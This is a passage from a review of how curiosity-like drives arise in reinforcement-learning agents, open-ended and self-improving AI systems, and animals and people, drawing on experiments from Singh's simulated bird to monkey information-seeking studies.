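In one experiment, a simulated bird lives in a grid of nine squares. Three corridors run from left to right and join only at the left. A worm sits at the far end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

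The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it as far ahead as necessary. But the model uses only what the bird observes at the moment, so it can't represent which corridors the bird has just checked. The candidate rewards all have the form

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The search chose a and b.

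| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Food only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model led it to expect worms where it had found them before, and it usually got stuck. The winning reward made the bird go round the corridors systematically, and it ate nearly seven times as many worms as the random bird. Under this reward, the bird gets 0.15 for eating a worm and 0.89 for doing something it hasn't done for ten steps.

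So a search for fitness can produce a strong drive to explore. However, Singh and colleagues wrote the formula and included the novelty term because they expected it to help. The search could have made b zero or negative, but it could not have added the term itself. The term also rewards the bird for returning, after a while away, to squares it already knows well, which makes it closer to restlessness than to a wish to know.

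In another of their experiments, the reward encourages something more like play. An agent lives with two boxes, and food escapes from a box unless the agent eats it right after starting to open the lid. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards made hunger slightly less unpleasant whenever a box was half open, so the agent spent the foodless half of its life opening boxes and was ready when food appeared. Some other rewards made agents keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

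### Making up for limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that wanting something other than food can help an agent find food because the internal reward makes up for the agent's limits. They first varied how far ahead the bird could plan, this time in a version where it could always see the worm. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. With a few steps of planning, the novelty reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. Reaching the worm never required looking more than eight steps ahead, and once the bird could plan that far, no internal reward did better than a reward for food.

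They then tried other limits. The table gives worms eaten per 10,000 steps, averaged over long runs. In the last column, the top row is for an agent without the limit, and the other two rows are for the best agent that works around the difficulty.

| The agent's limit | What the best reward added to food | Food only | Best reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't remember which corridors it has checked | A bonus for actions it hasn't taken recently | 0.09 | 745 | 1,153 |
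| It can't tell two squares in a dark room apart | A large penalty where its model is wrong, and a small bonus for rarely tried actions | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| Its model ignores a link between the wind and the worm's position | The same penalty and bonus, with slightly different weights | 335 | 806 | 826 |

A bird that remembered where it had looked, and had no reward for novelty, ate about 50% more worms than the restless one. The dark room fits even less well with the view that selection favours curiosity. The search selected a reward that makes the agent avoid places it predicts badly, roughly the opposite of the reward Pathak and colleagues gave their agents. This agent could never learn to model the dark room, so time spent there was wasted. In a fifth experiment, a learner had to swing a jointed arm above a line, and the best reward was for the height of the arm's tip, which has nothing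 to do with curiosity. An agent's limits can give a designer reason to add an internal reward, but which reward to add depends on the limit.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal, and that the possible gain shrinks as better agents become available. They have not proved this, but it is plausible, because an agent that already follows the best plan for catching worms can't catch more by wanting something else. Singh and colleagues quote a stronger claim from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, that an agent that fully understood the causal structure of the world would do strictly better if it wanted only descendants than if it also wanted food and sex.

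Even if these claims are true, a superintelligence could still benefit from a curiosity drive, because the drive's usefulness depends on how capable the agent is relative to its task. Planning eight steps ahead is enough in a world of nine squares, but a machine working on unsolved physics would still be limited relative to its problem.

### A reward learned over many lifetimes

Trying 54,000 rewards one by one is practical only in tiny worlds. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, let a neural network learn the reward instead. The network takes the agent's life history so far as input and outputs a reward at each step. The agent starts each life with random behaviour and learns from these rewards alone. The experimenters then adjust the network, which carries over from one life to the next, to increase the total *task* reward that agents collect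 in a lifetime.

In one test, an invisible goal stays in the same place for an agent's life of 200 episodes and moves when a new life begins. Without being programmed to reward novelty, the network learned to reward agents for visiting new places until they found the goal, and then for going straight back to it. Agents with a standard novelty bonus, or with the curiosity reward of Pathak and colleagues, kept exploring after finding the goal, which made them worse at using it.

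Another test shows more precisely what the network had learned to reward. In each life, the agent encounters three objects whose values are fixed but unknown to it. Object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The network learned to reward agents for trying A and C, then for returning to the better one, and to discourage them from ever touching B. The agents didn't know B's exact value either, but learning it wouldn't help them because B can never be better than C. A reward for information gain would have sent them to B as well, so the learned reward follows the value of information, at least in this small world.

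This worked only when the network received the agent's whole history as input. In three of the four worlds, evaluating the network over the agent's whole life instead of a single episode also helped. Trying A may bring an immediate loss, so a network evaluated on single episodes would learn to discourage it. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes another solution for language models: giving exploratory attempts no reward, so that only later attempts drive learning.

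### Exploring for the task reward alone

Designers can also leave out the internal reward and train the agent's behaviour directly. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent practises on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. One such method, RL², gives the agent a memory that lasts its whole life and trains it to maximise total task reward over that life. If checking an object early leads to more reward later, training strengthens the habit of checking.

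Zheng and colleagues found that RL² did better than their learned reward on the same tasks. RL² agents already knew how to move around and what to look for, while agents trained with the learned reward started from random behaviour. But when the experimenters reversed the agent's controls, so that "left" meant right and "up" meant down, RL² did badly, while the learned reward could still train a new agent. The learned reward also worked for agents with extra actions or a different learning algorithm. A reward specifies what to achieve, so agents that act or learn differently can use it.

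In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) asked what an agent needs in order to explore without being rewarded for exploring. They proposed three conditions: tasks that repeat, a memory of earlier attempts, and training that gives an action credit for reward in later episodes. Their agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model retrained to estimate the value of actions. It played a three-armed slot machine and Frozen Lake, a game in which it must cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes. Each machine or grid stayed the same for 30 episodes on average. The scores below run from 0 for random play to 1 for an agent that already knows the answer.

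| Condition removed | Slot machine | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Repetition: each task lasts one episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory: the agent sees only its last 32 tokens (slot machine) or 64 (Frozen Lake) | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Credit for later episodes | Little change | 0.41 |

On the slot machine, the full agent beat Thompson sampling, which scored 0.61. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration can emerge from a purely greedy objective, and that it disappears without repetition or memory.

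The scores support the first conclusion better than the second, because they measure reward, not exploration. If each slot machine lasts only one episode, nothing the agent learns about it can be useful, so even a very curious agent would score about 0. Thompson sampling, which explores by design, scored −0.07 there. An agent without memory might also explore all the time and forget what it found. To show that exploration had stopped, the experimenters would have needed to count how often agents gave up reward to try something uncertain.

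Surprisingly, the slot-machine agent did about as well when its training counted only the current episode's reward. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network's value estimates vary as if drawn at random from the plausible values, so choosing the highest estimate amounts to a rough form of Thompson sampling, but they acknowledge that they have no theory to support this. If they are right, the agent's exploration comes from this variation rather than from a drive to learn or a prediction that it will learn something. In Frozen Lake, where a discovery takes longer to become useful, removing credit for later episodes lowered the score.

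The experimenters also helped the agent. They trained it on records of random play, so it never had to find its own training data, and they filled its memory with random moves before each test. Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment directly, but related work supports the importance of repetition. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent by the best of several tries. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the right-hand arm is the rewarding one with probability 0.75. An agent with one try should always pick the right-hand arm. If only the better of two independent tries counts, it does best to pick the right-hand arm 75 per cent of the time, which raises its expected score from 0.75 to about 0.81. With three tries, the best share falls to about 63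 per cent.

Their method did better than a standard learner with a bonus for random behaviour on a set of simplified Atari games, and about as well as that learner on Craftax, a larger survival game. It has no exploration bonus, but they chose to count only the best try, so it is a less clear case than RL² of exploration arising from ordinary task reward.

### When selection would produce a drive

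Whether selection produces a drive depends partly on what one generation can pass to the next. If each learner inherits only its reward and no knowledge, that reward has to motivate any useful exploration. Inheriting a drive is also more robust than inheriting behaviour if bodies and surroundings keep changing. If a trained network can pass on its behaviour directly, as in RL², selection can produce skilled exploration without a separate reward for it. AI developers routinely copy trained networks, so their situation is usually closer to RL².

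Even then, the agent might learn to seek novelty for its own sake by accident. If looking at new things nearly always led to reward in training, a habit of looking at everything new would earn almost as much reward as carefully estimating the value of each look, so training would do little to favour the careful estimate. Zheng and colleagues' reward network learned to ignore B because it encountered useless information in every lifetime. Nobody gave Rentschler and Roberts's agent the payment test, and their set-up would have made it difficult, since tasks ended at random and the agent could not predict which attempt would be its last.

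A drive that roughly substitutes for learning may also stop working when the agent gets better at satisfying it. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. When the agent switches the machine on, it can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display goes dark, or keep a display that responds to its buttons with partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it has nothing to learn from it. The paper proves that agents that perfectly maximise any of several common rewards, including rewards for surprise and for control over what they will see, choose the display. An agent with a count-based novelty bonus also chooses it if the agent plans for at least 64 steps. A reward for the total information gained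 avoids such mistakes when the number of possible worlds is finite.

Selection also sets the strength of a drive to suit the world where selection happens. Armstrong's ideal designer would keep curiosity from overriding the agent's main goal. The search in the worm experiment selected only for worms eaten, but it produced a bird that values going somewhere different about six times as much as eating. This did no harm in a world of nine squares, where moving somewhere different soon brought the bird to a worm. In a large world with much to explore and very few worms, the same bird might hardly eat.

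## Open-ended learning systems that set their own tasks

Singh and colleagues fixed the bird's world and task in advance, so it never has to do anything but hunt worms. Other systems generate new tasks as they learn, so they still have something to learn after mastering the old ones. If these systems succeed because their agents have a drive for novelty, that would be evidence that powerful learners need curiosity.

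### When a system counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as designs, theorems or game-playing programs. The observer studies the first t of them and tries to predict a later one, number T, with an expected error of ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

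- Novelty: for every t and T there is a later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- Learnability: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Studying more artifacts always makes a given later one easier to predict.

Suppose that after seeing t artifacts, an observer predicts the T-th with an error of T − t. After ten artifacts, the error is 10 for the 20th and 20 for the 30th, so the sequence is novel because later artifacts are harder to predict. After fifteen, the error for the 20th has fallen to 5, so the sequence is also learnable because seeing more artifacts improves the prediction.

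AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, meets Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness while it is training, if we count its successive versions as artifacts. Its moves surprise human experts, who can improve by studying them, but later versions surprise them again. The definition also allows a system to be open-ended only up to some time limit. AdA, an agent that trained on a pool of 25 billion possible tasks, stopped producing much novelty after about a month.

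Television static is not open-ended because once the observer knows that every pixel is random, later frames are no harder to predict than the next one. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels may stay novel, but it isn't learnable, because seeing the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next. Yudkowsky's encryption box fails to be open-ended for a similar reason.

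A finished Go program also fails, however well it plays, because it never changes. Once an observer has modelled it, its later games are no harder to predict. The result can also depend on the observer, since one that already knew perfect play would find nothing new even in a Go program that was still improving.

Neither condition mentions what the system wants. Both concern only its products and someone else's attempts to predict them.

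### Generating, filtering, training and keeping

Most of these systems work in a loop. Take a program that teaches simulated robots to walk:

1. It generates new obstacle courses by altering old ones, perhaps by widening a gap.
2. It filters out courses that are too easy, hopelessly hard or much like earlier ones.
3. It trains robots on the courses that remain.
4. It keeps courses and robots in an archive, because a mediocre robot may turn out to be a good starting point for a better one.

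Schmidhuber's PowerPlay was an early relative, with a filter that accepted only tasks the old program couldn't solve.

The filter is the difficult part because it has to predict what a learner will get from a task, which is the problem Herrmann and Schmidhuber study. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) argues that raising the difficulty isn't enough and that the learner must also discover skills it can reuse and combine. Otherwise it may collect tricks that each work for only one task.

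Some designers ask a language model which tasks are interesting, assuming it has absorbed human taste from its training data. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) objects that these systems don't compare the model's judgement with what people actually select. In any case, the standard for what is interesting comes from the designers or from human writing, and the learner doesn't have to share it.

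### Novelty search and POET

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search, which ignores the objective. It evolves controllers for simulated robots and scores each one by the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar behaviours found so far. In a maze, a robot's behaviour can be defined as where it ends up. If the three nearest earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the robot scores 2.

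*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports that searching for novel behaviour significantly outperformed searching for the objective itself, both in mazes and in teaching a two-legged robot to walk. In a maze, a search that rewards closeness to the exit can fail because the robots collect in a dead end beside the exit. The researchers chose to score novelty and decided which differences in behaviour would count. The robot never receives this score. Its controller turns sensor readings into movements, and the search breeds from that controller if the robot ends up somewhere unusual. By contrast, Singh and colleagues' bird received its novelty reward and learned from it.

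*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that both invents problems and learns to solve them. POET alters obstacle courses for two-legged walkers, trains a walker on each course, and occasionally moves a walker to a different course. The designers chose the rules for accepting new courses and decided to score walkers on how well they cross their courses. According to Hughes and colleagues, POET's walkers eventually managed courses that direct training on them could not solve. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing novelty once its walkers can cross every kind of terrain its design allows.

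### Programs that improve programs

Google DeepMind (2025) uses a similar loop in AlphaEvolve to improve code. A person writes the instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator. Language models suggest changes, the evaluator runs and scores the resulting programs, and the best ones go into a database that the models draw on for their next suggestions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the database also preserves variety, for example in the length and complexity of programs.

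The best-known result in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Strassen's 1969 method recursively takes 49. The system searched for a better score throughout and preserved variety only to avoid getting stuck.

In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), coding agents rewrite their own code. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the system tests its changes instead of proving that they help. It starts with an archive containing one coding agent, built around a language model whose weights never change. At each step, an agent from the archive reads records of its performance on programming tests, proposes an improvement to its own code and implements it. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code.

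An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. This heuristic encourages exploration by giving agents with few offspring more chances to reproduce, without rewarding any of them for being unusual. After 80 rounds, the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents. A version that kept only its latest agent did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

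The researchers had written the procedure that turned test results into ideas for improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite that procedure too. In one pair of tasks, the agents had to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and write reward functions for training a four-legged robot. The researchers chose both tasks and how to score them. The table gives median scores from five runs on tasks that the agents had not seen during the search.

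| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Fixed improvement procedure | 0.000 | 0.213 |

The zeros exaggerate the difference in paper review. The starting agent scored zero because it wrote its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the correct format. The results also varied a lot, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for paper review without an archive runs from 0 to 0.56. An existing reviewing program scored 0.63, and the older Darwin Gödel Machine, after people had adapted it to the two tasks, was not significantly worse than the new system.

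The agents' new improvement procedures also worked on a different kind of task. When the researchers froze them and used them to improve a program that marks answers to olympiad maths problems, its median score rose from 0 to 0.63 in 50 rounds. The original procedure produced no gain in the median run. The agents had added a log of their results and a memory for lessons from earlier attempts, a good example of gathering information as a means to a higher score. In one stored note, they recorded that a recent version was accepting 94 per cent of papers, and in the next they proposed stricter criteria.

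Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The tasks and the evaluation never changed, and in the main experiments the agents couldn't alter the rule for choosing parents.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

An agent that chooses its own goals, which researchers call autotelic, comes closer to having curiosity of its own. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) built one from a small language model. It acts in a text-based world called Little-Zoo, where it can pick things up, grow plants with water and then raise animals on the right food. The researchers gave it 25,000 goals to choose from, of which 80 per cent were impossible. An impossible goal might be to grow a lion where there is no water. Only about 25 goals involved raising a carnivore, the hardest thing the agent could do.

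A second copy of the language model learns to estimate the agent's chance of reaching each goal. The system compares its current estimate with an older one:

learning progress = | chance of success now − chance of success earlier |

If the agent's success at growing a certain plant has risen from 20 to 50 per cent, that goal scores 0.3. A goal that it always reaches scores 0, and so does an impossible one. At first the system picks all its goals at random. Later it picks one in five at random and the rest in proportion to their scores. A drop in success also raises a goal's score, so the agent goes back to skills it is forgetting.

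The agent practised for 500,000 episodes in each of eight runs. With MAGELLAN, it reached at least 90 per cent success in every category of achievable goal. It didn't reach this level when it chose goals uniformly at random or when it tracked progress on each goal separately. When experts sorted the goals into groups in advance, the agent learned even faster with a simpler measure of progress, partly because it could rule out all the impossible goals together.

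The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its current goal and 0 for failing. It gets no extra reward for learning, so learning progress only affects which goal it practises next. The system as a whole arguably prefers goals on which it is improving, but a user could remove the goal chooser after training and keep an agent that follows instructions. The designers also supplied the list of goals, so the system did not invent its own.

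Other designers put the drive into the instructions. The prompt in *RSI-Env* (2026) tells an agent to improve its own capabilities but lets it decide which ones. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) notes that in an earlier system, where a language model proposed its own tasks, the designers had explicitly made proposing tasks one of its stages. (How language models choose goals when nobody gives them such instructions is a separate question.)

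### Does superintelligence require open-endedness?

Hughes and colleagues think superhuman intelligence requires open-ended learning. They define such intelligence as the ability to do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, which they think requires making discoveries. A model trained on a fixed collection of data can't keep surprising an observer who has learned to model that data. A better collection probably wouldn't solve the problem, because people seldom keep full records of how ideas and inventions develop. A superhuman system would therefore have to create its own data by forming hypotheses, testing them and building on the results, as scientists do.

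"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" concedes that a dataset sufficient for superintelligence might exist in principle, but argues that nobody is likely to be able to collect it efficiently in advance. The paper therefore treats open-endedness as the most practical route to superintelligence, not a logical requirement.

A system can be superhuman without being open-ended. The finished Go program no longer produces anything new, but it still beats every human. The same would be true of a machine that outperformed people at all their present tasks and then stopped changing. Hughes and colleagues say something similar about algorithms that build general AI, which might produce nothing further once they reached their target. Open-endedness could therefore be essential for creating a superintelligence but unnecessary afterwards.

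Under the learnability condition, a machine whose discoveries became too advanced for any human to follow would stop being open-ended for human observers just as it became more superhuman. Hughes and colleagues accept this and want designers to build systems that people can still understand. That is a sensible aim for safety, but open-endedness for humans still can't be a property of every possible superintelligence.

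### From an open-ended process to a curious agent

Even if superintelligence required an open-ended process, the agents in that process might not want novelty. Hughes and colleagues illustrate their definition of open-endedness with a research lab whose papers keep surprising and teaching a student elsewhere. The lab could do this even if all its scientists cared only about their salaries. Evolution has also produced novelty for billions of years. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes giraffes and caterpillars as two of its solutions to the problem of eating leaves, though a giraffe wants the leaves and has no interest in whether its way of getting them is new.

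The systems described above differ in where they put the drive.

| System | What the score measures | Where a drive for novelty or learning sits |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Difference from earlier behaviour | Outer loop |
| POET | Success on each obstacle course | Outer loop, which looks for new courses |
| AlphaEvolve | Whatever the user's evaluator measures | Neither; the loop preserves variety as a heuristic |
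| Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents | Performance on fixed tests | Neither; the loop favours neglected agents as a heuristic |
| MAGELLAN | Success at the current goal | Outer loop, which chooses the goals |

None of these systems puts the drive in the reward of the agent that does the task. Pathak and colleagues' game-playing agents were rewarded for curiosity, but that didn't make them open-ended. An agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck watching a television that shows random noise, and one that never stops learning may just cycle through the same few strategies.

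An open-ended loop could still produce a curious agent. If coding agents that investigated odd features of their tests tended to have better descendants, selection might favour a habit of investigating everything odd. Researchers could look for this habit with the payment test, by checking whether an evolved agent would use some of its limited attempts to get information that couldn't affect its score.

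But the loop doesn't need such agents, and it works for many goals. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells customers to specify their own measures of success. A paperclip manufacturer could measure success by the number of paperclips made from each tonne of steel, and the loop would then select the programs that wasted the least wire.

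## Curiosity in humans and other animals

Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to shape what animals find rewarding, so their behavior shows what kinds of drives it can produce. If animals want knowledge for its own sake, they should give something up for information they can't use. Psychologists were studying curiosity in animals long before anyone tested this.

### Puzzles without food

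In 1950, Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys kept solving mechanical puzzles although they got no food for it. This didn't fit the early behaviourist view that rewards such as food and water explain most animal learning, and Harlow concluded that monkeys have a basic drive to manipulate things. In the same year, Daniel Berlyne published a study of novelty as a cause of exploration. Animals inspect a new or surprising object, then lose interest as it becomes familiar. Berlyne later borrowed ideas from information theory and argued that curiosity serves to reduce uncertainty. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work along with studies showing that rats learn the layout of a maze without any reward and spend more time in its unfamiliar parts.

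These experiments show that animals explore without immediate reward, but not that they value knowledge for its own sake. A rat in a maze can't know that it will never need what it learns about the layout. Wang and Hayden propose that curiosity exists to motivate this kind of learning, which gives an animal a mental map it can use later.

### Monkeys that want to know now

A better test offers an animal information about an outcome it cannot change. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) ran such a test with two rhesus macaques. On each trial, a monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it and received either a big or a small drink of water a few seconds later. Both sizes were equally likely whichever target it chose. One target was followed by a shape that showed which drink was coming,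 and the other by a random shape that gave no information about the drink.

Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative target about 80 per cent of the time and the other nearly always. The information brought them no extra water, but it might have helped them enjoy the water more, for instance by giving them time to tense their cheeks and swish it around. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore added a second shape that always revealed the outcome well before the water arrived, so that the monkeys could prepare equally well whichever target they chose. The monkeys still preferred to know at once. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative colour.

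The experimenters also recorded 47 brain cells that they identified as dopamine neurons. Such neurons typically fire more when an animal learns that it can expect a better reward, such as a big drink. Many of them also responded to the target that indicated information was coming, and did so more strongly in the monkey with the stronger preference for it. This looks much like the intrinsic reward an engineer might build into a learning system, except that it evolved.

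### The price of an early answer

*Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, 2015) measured how much water monkeys would give up for early news of a gamble's result. The monkeys chose between two gambles for water, and the length of a bar on the screen showed how big each prize would be, according to Indiana Public Media's *Gambling Monkeys*. They had to wait several seconds for the result, but could choose to learn straight away whether they had won. The University of Rochester reports that they would accept about 25 per cent less water to find out early.

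Researchers have run similar tests on other species. Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023), in *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, used smells to signal to mice whether water was coming. The rest of the table comes from the review by Ajuwon and colleagues.

| Animal | Prefers advance notice? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaques | Yes | About a quarter of the water |
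| Mice | Yes | Some water |
| Rats | Yes, unless the price is very high | Some food |
| Pigeons and starlings | Yes | Up to four fifths of the food |
| Goldfish | No sign of it | Not applicable |
| Invertebrates | No data | No data |

The goldfish had learned what the signals meant and still showed no preference for them.

Nearly all these experiments offer an animal information about its own next meal or drink, which is very different from the lamp in the sealed room. An animal could want to know whether water is coming without being interested in anything else. Ajuwon and colleagues suggest testing whether animals also seek information about other individuals or the structure of their habitat. They find the evidence for humanlike curiosity most convincing in rhesus macaques.

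### Magic tricks and electric shocks

People will take risks for knowledge that has nothing to do with a later reward. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed 45 videos of magic tricks and 45 pictures of food to 32 volunteers who had not eaten for at least two hours. After each item, the volunteers rated how much they wanted the trick's secret or the food, then saw a wheel of fortune with a chance of losing between one in six and five in six. They could decline to play. If they played and won, they might get the secret or the food after the experiment. If they lost, they could expect more electric shock, at a level the experimenters had set beforehand to be uncomfortable but not painful.

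The volunteers played less often when a shock was more likely, and more often when they were more curious. In the statistical model, each one-unit increase in rating multiplied the odds of playing by about 3.2 for magic tricks and 3.1 for food. A second experiment, with 29 people, found no evidence that curiosity led people to play by making them misjudge their chances. The researchers then scanned the brains of 61 people, half of whom saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks. The striatum, a region involved in reward, was more active when people chose to play, whether the prize was an answer or food. In this group, the desire for food influenced choices more than curiosity did.

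Nobody received a shock, but the threat seems to have been credible. In the later experiments, where the researchers asked, 89 per cent of participants rated their expectation of a shock at 3 or more out of 5. The knowledge may have been useful, though, because someone who learns how a trick works can tell friends about it, whereas the monkeys had no use for early information about their drink.

Lau and colleagues compare this kind of curiosity to the urge a hungry person feels on seeing a menu. FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, in *The seductive lure of curiosity*, add that people ask for information even when it makes them feel bad. One example is *counterfactual* information, which is about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Recent research suggests that people have a strong urge to learn this, although it can lead to regret. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role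 of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, studied this urge using brain scans and a version of a game in which players pump up a balloon for money and lose the money if it bursts.

If curiosity is an urge of this kind, a person could pass the payment test by paying for useless information, but fail the self-editing test by choosing to remove their curiosity. Many people who can't resist crisps would gladly lose the craving, and someone who spends every evening reading about strangers' divorces might feel the same about the urge to read them. Others would refuse to give up their curiosity, as an agent with knowledge as a final goal would, but the payment test doesn't distinguish them from people who would gladly lose it.

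### Good news, relief and old foraging rules

An animal might also choose the informative option because it likes good news. In Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's task, suppose a big drink counts as 1 and a small one as 0. A monkey expects 0.5 before the signal, so good news raises its expectation by 0.5 and bad news lowers it by 0.5. If the monkey feels bad news only half as strongly, the signal is worth

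0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125

on average, and the monkey will choose it without caring about knowledge at all. Economists and psychologists have a related theory about savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to something. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* presents a model of this kind that accounts for a later experiment, in which monkeys preferred a target that always led to information over one that did so half the time, and preferred that one over a target that never did.

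Pigeons fit the good-news account well. They don't seem to seek out signals that announce only bad outcomes, though an animal that wanted to reduce uncertainty should. Rats fit it less well, because they prefer the informative option even when no conspicuous signal announces the food. People sometimes choose to look at pictures of death and violence, which is hard to explain as savouring good news. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* found that this choice engages the striatum too. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb, 2016) concludes that both a desire to reduce uncertainty and a liking for positive signals guide where monkeys look.

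Another possibility is that uncertainty is unpleasant and information brings relief. An animal that wanted only relief would be content with anything that stopped the discomfort, including forgetting the question. It should also avoid uncertainty, but macaques in other experiments chose a drink of variable size over a fixed one, though Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out that they may just have been drawn to the occasional large drink. A general dislike of uncertainty should also make animals equally keen on news about rewards and punishments, yet *A prefrontal network integrates preferences for advance information about uncertain rewards* (2021) found that attitudes to the two are separable in both behaviour and neural activity.

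Birds may give up so much food for information because they follow a foraging rule that works in the wild. Ajuwon and colleagues describe a model of this by Marco Vasconcelos and others, based on experiments with starlings. For example, one kind of bush might have food one time in ten, and the bird can see at once whether it does. Reaching that food takes 10 seconds. A second kind has food half the time, but the bird must search for 10 seconds to find out. In the wild, a bird leaves the first kind immediately if it sees no food, so a hundred visits yield 10 meals in 100 seconds, or one every 10 seconds. A hundred visits to the second kind yield 50 meals in 1,000 seconds, or one every 20 seconds. The first kind is therefore twice as good, provided that the next bush is close by. In the laboratory, the bird must wait the 10 seconds even after it learns that no food is coming, so choosing the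 first kind gives it only a fifth as much food as choosing the second.

On this account, the bird follows a rule for getting food, and the experimenter has put it in a situation where the rule fails. The original model didn't explain why rats give up on information when they must sacrifice a great deal for it, though researchers have since extended it to cover differences between species. Wanting to know could also have begun as a means to getting food and then become a final goal. Similarly, people probably like sugar because their ancestors needed the energy, but they want the sweetness itself and will drink diet cola to get it.

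### What people choose to learn

Researchers use experiments on attention and free choice to study which information learners prefer. According to Schmidhuber's theory, learners should prefer whatever they are getting better at predicting, and early evidence for something like this came from babies. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed sequences of events to infants aged 7 and 8 months and used a model of an ideal learner to calculate how improbable each event was. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. An agent rewarded for prediction error would have kept watching the most surprising events.

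Infants' preference for moderate complexity doesn't prove that they track their own learning progress, since they might just prefer a certain amount of stimulation. But *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* describes earlier studies in which the maximum complexity that infants preferred increased with age. A learner that followed its own progress would also move on to more complex patterns as the old ones became easy.

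Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, measured learning progress directly. They analysed the choices of 382 people who were paid a flat $1 to play an online game. Players guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked, and could switch freely among four families of monsters for 250 turns. The first family's tastes followed a simple rule, the second added an irrelevant feature, and the third depended on two features together. The fourth family's tastes were random, so nobody could learn them.

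Researchers told about half the players to learn as much as possible about all four families and that they would be tested. These players spent 37 per cent of their turns on the random family, much as the game-playing agents kept watching the television. The others, who could do as they pleased, spent 33 per cent of their turns on the easiest family and 23 per cent on the random one. Even so, 52 of these 186 players mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test.

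To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each activity the score

w₁ × share of recent guesses correct + w₂ × recent change in that share

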